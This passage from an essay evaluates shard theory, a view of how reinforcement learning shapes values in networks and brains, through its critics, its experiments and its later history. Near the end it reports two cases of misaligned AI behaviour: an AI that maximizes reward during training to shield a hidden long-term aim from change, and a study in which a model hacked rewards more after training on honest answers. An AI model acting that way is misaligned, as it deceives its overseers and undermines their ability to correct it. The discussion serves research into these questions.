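The assumption about the cortex matters much less for artificial networks, because their weights start out random and developers choose their rewards. Proof that evolution had wired a fear of death into humans would not change the maze agent's tendency to turn towards nearby cheese. Turner told Miller that the first assumption was not essential to his account of how shards form, although he would trust that account less if the assumption were false. Bose thinks that shard theory is correct about very basic reinforcement learning systems, and is unsure only whether more advanced ones would develop higher-level goals that control the rest.

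If humans have intricate inborn circuits, Pope and Turner would have less reason for optimism about copying human development, because AI developers would have to reproduce those circuits too. But Turner thought that a way for genes to reach learned concepts would be enormous news for alignment, provided that engineers could copy it.

The cultural objection applies more directly to language models than the genetic one does. If people acquire most of their values through language, that supports the view that a model's values come mainly from pretraining.

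## Whether shard theory explains or only redescribes

Someone could accept nearly everything Pope and Turner say about learning and still think that the word "shard" adds nothing. Some critics hold that the theory renames what machine-learning researchers already assumed about networks. Others think that its true parts were published before 2022, or that it is empty because a shard can explain any behaviour. The last two complaints are in tension, because a theory with true parts is not empty.

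### Heuristics under another name

Richard Ngo, who wrote the 2023 essay on value systematization, said he felt frustrated whenever shard theory came up, because he considered it neither a theory nor a hypothesis. Many machine-learning researchers, especially those sceptical of deep learning, assume by default that a network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Ngo thought Pope and Turner had mostly restated that assumption.

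Ngo found a related idea more useful, which he traced to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*. Simple heuristics combine into larger parts, which combine again, and the higher-level parts are more goal-directed. The September 2022 essay said that shards consist of smaller shards, but also that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo thought shard theory's supporters were so determined to rebut the picture of a single rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards.

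Another critic preferred shard theory to both the heuristics view and the maximizer view, but found the same gap in it. The theory starts with rules such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have their own beliefs and negotiate with one another. How a system gets from one to the other was already the mystery about advanced AI, and the critic thought shard theory had raised the same question again about the shards within an agent.

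The September essay supplies a little of what is missing. A baby who has learned what her movements lead to can acquire the rule "if this movement should bring a pouch into view, make it", which is a simple form of planning. If she keeps turning from the juice to an adult and back, she gets neither, so reinforcement should favour some way of settling on one plan. This lets her plan about one step ahead, which is far short of negotiation. Turner agreed that a substantial gap remained.

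He replied to Ngo that "assume heuristics" usually suggests a collection of shallow statistical rules. He meant interlocking heuristics that gradually build up into intelligence, and he cared about the order in which they develop. That is a real difference of emphasis, but it gives no way to tell which networks would not fit the description.

Fabien Roger pressed this point in a comment on the September essay. He compared the theory's picture of the brain to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which has one part that encodes the board, one that proposes moves and one that estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seemed to replace the last part with shards. But that part is already a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts. Roger asked whether sharding was an understandable way to describe any network, or a claim that the brain's network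 is of a particular kind.

A little algebra shows why the answer matters. Suppose an agent scores each action a in situation s by adding the outputs of two shards:

z(s, a) = f(s, a) + g(s, a).

Then for any function h at all,

z(s, a) = [f(s, a) + h(s, a)] + [g(s, a) − h(s, a)].

One can describe any network that scores actions as a sum of "shards" in endlessly many ways. If a cheese shard gives a step 3 points and a corner shard gives it 2, one could just as well say that they give it 1 and 4, because the total is the same and so is the agent's behavior. Calling a network a sum of shards is therefore informative only if one way of dividing it is special, for instance because the parts formed separately or because researchers can remove one and leave the other working.

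### What a translation leaves over

Beren Millidge's *An ML Interpretation of Shard Theory* tries to restate the theory in ordinary technical terms. He begins with the argument that a trained policy need not aim at reward, which had once confused him, and explains it by distinguishing two kinds of inference. *Direct* inference works out the best action afresh in each situation. *Amortized* inference trains a network to produce an answer in one pass, so that future decisions reuse past computation. Policy-gradient training is amortized, and the policy it produces stores behaviours that earned reward without necessarily aiming at reward. This part of the theory therefore translates completely into a distinction that researchers already had.

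The shards do not disappear in the same way. Millidge took them to be loosely coupled subnetworks, each producing a behaviour that was rewarded in the past. A subnetwork becomes active when the situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and it competes with the others through something like the exponential rule in the example of the baby and the juice. From this he drew the empirical claims that the network does most of its processing by favouring and opposing actions, rather than by first interpreting the situation and then choosing a single action, and that its parts are fairly separable.

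Either claim could be false, and experiments on small agents bear on both.

| How the network might be organized | What should happen when researchers alter one part | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circuits that each favour certain actions | One drive weakens and the others carry on | The agent with Diamond and Ghost modules, whose designers built in the separation |
| Separate circuits that each interpret the situation | The agent acts on a false picture of its surroundings | The maze agent's cheese-tracking channels |
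| One tightly connected circuit | Several behaviours change together | The agent that used the same channels for all three keys |

When Millidge wrote, the evidence on separability came mostly from networks trained without reinforcement learning. In an image classifier, Chris Olah had found curve detectors that fed fur detectors, which fed dog detectors, so intertwined that they looked like one big circuit. Language models seemed to contain more independent circuits, possibly because each layer adds its output to its input. Millidge knew of almost no studies of reasonably large policy-gradient networks. The small ones researchers have examined since do not show the clean separation that his version of the theory requires. However, Pope and Turner's own definition, which nobody has made precise, does not clearly require it.

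### Ideas that others had already published

One reviewer of the September essay wrote that most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of these were original. The reviewer traced them mainly to models of the mind as many agents and to *active inference*, which explains both perception and action as ways of reducing errors in the brain's predictions. The reviewer found most of the essay's original claims confused, including its argument about the genome.

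The reviewer also thought the new vocabulary did harm by hiding the existing research from alignment researchers and making it harder for people who knew that research to contribute. The reviewer suggested that LessWrong may encourage this, because writers there get more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the old one. But the reviewer credited the essay with making the ideas visible and leading some people at AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values.

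Kaj Sotala's subagent posts are the clearest precedent for shard theory. His subagents make bids, and a mechanism chooses between them based partly on reinforcement and partly on which subagents have predicted well before. He also described how reinforcement can produce what looks like a motive. If anger often gets someone into trouble, their mind may learn to replace it with confusion, until they seem to have a part that wants to prevent anger, when reward has only strengthened a rule. This is very close to a shard that influences planning in whatever ways have led to reward.

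When Sotala pointed out the overlap, Chan replied that he should have reviewed those posts and would have classed them as closer to shard theory than to other subagent models. Sotala had gradually begun using words like "subsystems" because he thought "agent" implied too much purpose.

Readers named other similar theories. In Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, many parallel processes compete for a place in consciousness. In behavioural economics, Bernheim had argued that people often construct a preference only when they have to choose, and that the weights they give to different parts of their experience vary with context. The reply to the comparison with Bernheim was that shard theory offers a hypothesis about where such context-sensitive preferences come from. This is also the best reply to the general charge of unoriginality. The drives, the bidding and the dependence on context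 all had precedents, but Pope and Turner tied them to a specific history of reinforcement and to concepts the learner acquires by prediction.

Millidge remarked that much of shard theory seemed to reinvent behaviourism for agents that behaviourism describes correctly. Behaviourists also explained behaviour by past conditioning rather than a desire for reward. Turner replied that behaviourism was wrong and importantly different, quoting notes he had made after reading about it for a few minutes. The two theories do differ, because a juice shard depends on the baby's internal picture of where the juice is, and behaviourists tried to explain behaviour without such pictures.

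However, the same evidence often supports both accounts. One reader cited the case of Little Albert, an 11-month-old boy, in support of shard theory. The psychologists Watson and Rayner struck a steel bar behind him whenever he touched a white rat, and he came to fear the rat, a rabbit and a Santa Claus mask with a cotton beard. Any theory of conditioning would predict this.

### Whether a shard can explain anything

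Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions. The reply was that the easiest way to refute the theory is to refute one of its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain does not learn by reinforcement. Experiments on the shards themselves are harder, because a person's values should depend sensitively on past rewards, and suitable rewards could produce many different sets of values. The theory therefore does not rule out wide ranges of values or actions, and arguably it should not, since people do vary widely.

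Readers soon used this freedom. One suggested that grief returns in pangs because a dead spouse figures in many shards, each of which has to adjust separately. Readers also used similar reasoning to explain happiness and how meditators can feel pain without suffering. The grief explanation is appealing, but if grief usually came all at once, a reader could have attributed it to one large shard.

Turner denied that people can say "a shard made me do it" about absolutely anything. In psychologists' obedience experiments, an authoritative man in a lab coat got people to follow cruel orders. Turner explained this by drives to defer that had been rewarded most strongly around similar figures, and said the theory gives no reason to expect unusual deference around chihuahuas. As with Pope's sunflowers, nobody else expected such behavior either. But his explanation does imply a restriction, that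 a drive should be strongest in situations like those that formed it.

How much this restricts depends on what an investigator knows. Suppose the theory implies that a child whom a dog has bitten will avoid dogs with a probability of 90%, and that any other child will do so with a probability of 10%. If the investigator does not know the child's history and considers the two possibilities equally likely, the prediction is

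0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

If a person's reward history is unknown, shard theory can fit either outcome, because the investigator can infer a suitable history afterwards. If the history is on record, a series of children who still run up to dogs after being bitten would refute the theory. The complaint that shard theory only redescribes behaviour is therefore largely right about adults, whose rewards nobody has recorded, but much weaker for artificial agents, whose rewards developers can log. Even for those agents, the theory's predictions are only as precise as the investigator's account of which situations count as similar.

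### What the theory rules out

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, written by a participant in the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, argues that it is confused to ask whether one agrees with shard theory, because it is a bag of related claims that should each be evaluated separately. Anthis had pointed out that the essays on reward and on the genome do not use the word "shard", and he thought the September essay would lose very little if "value" replaced it throughout. In reply, Turner conceded that calling the work a theory may have been a mistake. He added that the argument about reward does not necessarily predict anything about separate drives inside a network. Confirming that argument would therefore not necessarily support the claim that networks contain shards.

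Some of shard theory's claims do rule things out, and some of what they rule out seems to happen. For example, some animals care for their first young at once, without ever having been rewarded for it, as the theory's defenders conceded. Another claim is that a network's architecture has little effect on its values. The small transformers that added numbers used a handful of frequencies, but Chan notes that a simpler kind of network of comparable size used up to 50. This suggests that architecture might affect values too, but doesn't show that it does, because a method of adding is not a value.

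The theory rules out much less about mature agents, at least in Turner's version. Like Udell, he thinks many minds made of shards would eventually settle into maximizing expected utility.

Pope made a riskier claim on AXRP, where he doubted a scenario from *Risks from Learned Optimization*. In that scenario, an AI with a long-term aim of its own earns as much reward as it can during training so that training won't change that aim. Pope applied the same logic to a person who wants there to be as many geese as possible. She should protect her love of geese by seeking the most rewarding experiences available, but taking a lot of cocaine for that purpose would obviously be a mistake.

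The argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on which computations the reward strengthens. Cocaine, for example, strengthens drug-taking. If an AI did its assigned work well to serve a hidden aim, it would earn reward for the planning that served that aim, and on Turner's account of reward, training would strengthen that planning. Shard theory can therefore support either side, depending on how the agent came to have the aim.

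### What it predicted that rivals did not

The best candidate from the maze project was the effect of straight-line distance, which did not fully replicate. Turner also offered less formal predictions. A critic complained that he used words such as "motivations" without defining them, so that nobody could tell whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. The critic also thought it a bad sign that the clearest summary of the theory came from outside his team. (That was Chan's list of theses, for which Nate Soares, who had argued against the diamond plan, offered a $3,000 prize.)

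Turner answered that his intuitions were informal but that people could still grade the predictions he drew from them. He predicted, roughly, that the agent tends to go to the top-right 5×5 squares and looks for cheese once it is there. He also predicted that it sometimes pursues the cheese and sometimes heads for that corner. The more specific first prediction did poorly, since the agent usually reached the cheese even when it lay outside those squares. The vaguer second one was correct, but most of the outside forecasters expected much the same.

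Turner claimed a clearer "win" in August 2025, citing *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, in which a model hacked more after being trained only on honest answers. He wrote that few people before 2022 had suggested that what a model learns depends on why it took the rewarded action. He also admitted that his prediction had been less precise than the finding.

Several readers thought that other ideas led to the same prediction. One recognized the method as prompt self-distillation, in which developers collect a model's answers under a special prompt, then train the model on those answers without the prompt, so that it behaves more as if the prompt were still there. Someone who knew this technique would have expected a prompt that encourages hacking to leave traces in the answers. But this reader was surprised by how well the effect survived after the researchers had removed the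 hacks.

Oliver Daniels objected that alignment researchers had widely discussed models that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022. Another reader replied that the model in the experiment had picked up a useless habit as a reflex, rather than earning its reward by pursuing a wrong goal. That distinction is fair and favours Turner. But a third reader thought that anyone could reach the result by thinking about how policy gradients work, and that the good parts of shard theory amounted to explaining policy gradients to people in AI safety. This reader thought those people had needed the explanation and that Pope and Turner deserved credit for it. Daniels doubted that people in AI safety had needed it, and instead credited the theory with drawing attention to the possibility of shaping an AI's desires through careful use of reward.

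### The experiments it prompted

Turner has a stronger case here. He proposed and ran the maze project, so there is no reason to doubt that shard theory led him to it. He wrote that he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit the theory deserved, and that the answer would probably depend on his team's recorded predictions. The team seems never to have reviewed those predictions in public.

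The reader who credited Turner's view mainly with suggesting the 2025 experiment argued that making a prediction involves thinking of a hypothesis and judging how likely it is, and that thinking of it is nearly always harder. This seems a good reason to give the view credit for the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that the theory is true, because a mistaken theory can also lead someone to a good experiment.

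A tool from Pope's group for detecting the effects of further training would take the old and new versions of a language model through many branching conversations, group the conversations by theme and count how many in each group came from each version. If 80% of a group about liking geese came from the retrained model, training had probably made it fonder of geese, a change nobody had thought to check for. Pope hoped GPT-4 could then read through perhaps a million such differences and pick out the worrying ones.

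This would be useful whether or not networks contain shards, and Pope said as much on AXRP. He thought that people who accept that deep learning can produce good values choose projects in much the same way as other researchers who align current systems. His worry about values changing as an AI retrains itself did shape the project, but he could have had that worry without shard theory.

### The program after 2023

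Turner later explained that he had stopped developing the theory partly because he "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. Some people told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or claimed to have invented them long ago, but these people did not seem to him to understand the ideas. He felt that he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions. Theoretical progress also seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several drives for different situations. He believes the maze agent later showed that they do. When LessWrong's readers reviewed the posts of 2022, he found that more of them had appreciated the work than he had realized.

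The group dispersed into other research. By June 2023, the theory's public Discord server was less active because most related projects had moved to a private channel for MATS participants. Turner went from CHAI to Google DeepMind, where he worked on steering Gemini, and kept mentoring newcomers through MATS. Pope continued work on his comparison tool with Roman Engeler and Owen Dudney, both former MATS participants, and Jacques Thibodeau, an independent researcher. Pope also considered Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI sympathetic, though he hesitated to call her a member of Team Shard. She was looking for directions in language models' activations that represent truth, and had found that an improved method also worked on an older type of network.

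People still debate the argument about reward, though they now rarely use the vocabulary of shards. Turner was still defending the argument in December 2025. One commenter observed that people who cite the 2022 essay on reward disagree widely about what follows from it. Drori's definition of a shard, proposed in 2025, is one of the few recent attempts to develop the concept itself.

Others now study the same questions in different terms. Mallen and Shlegeris write about kludges and fitness-seekers, and Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking. Daniels thought the theory's lasting contribution was its emphasis on messy heuristics rather than clean goals, and on the path of training rather than a preference for simple solutions. He complained that broad claims of novelty distracted people from the scientific questions the theory raised, such as how much the path of training matters.
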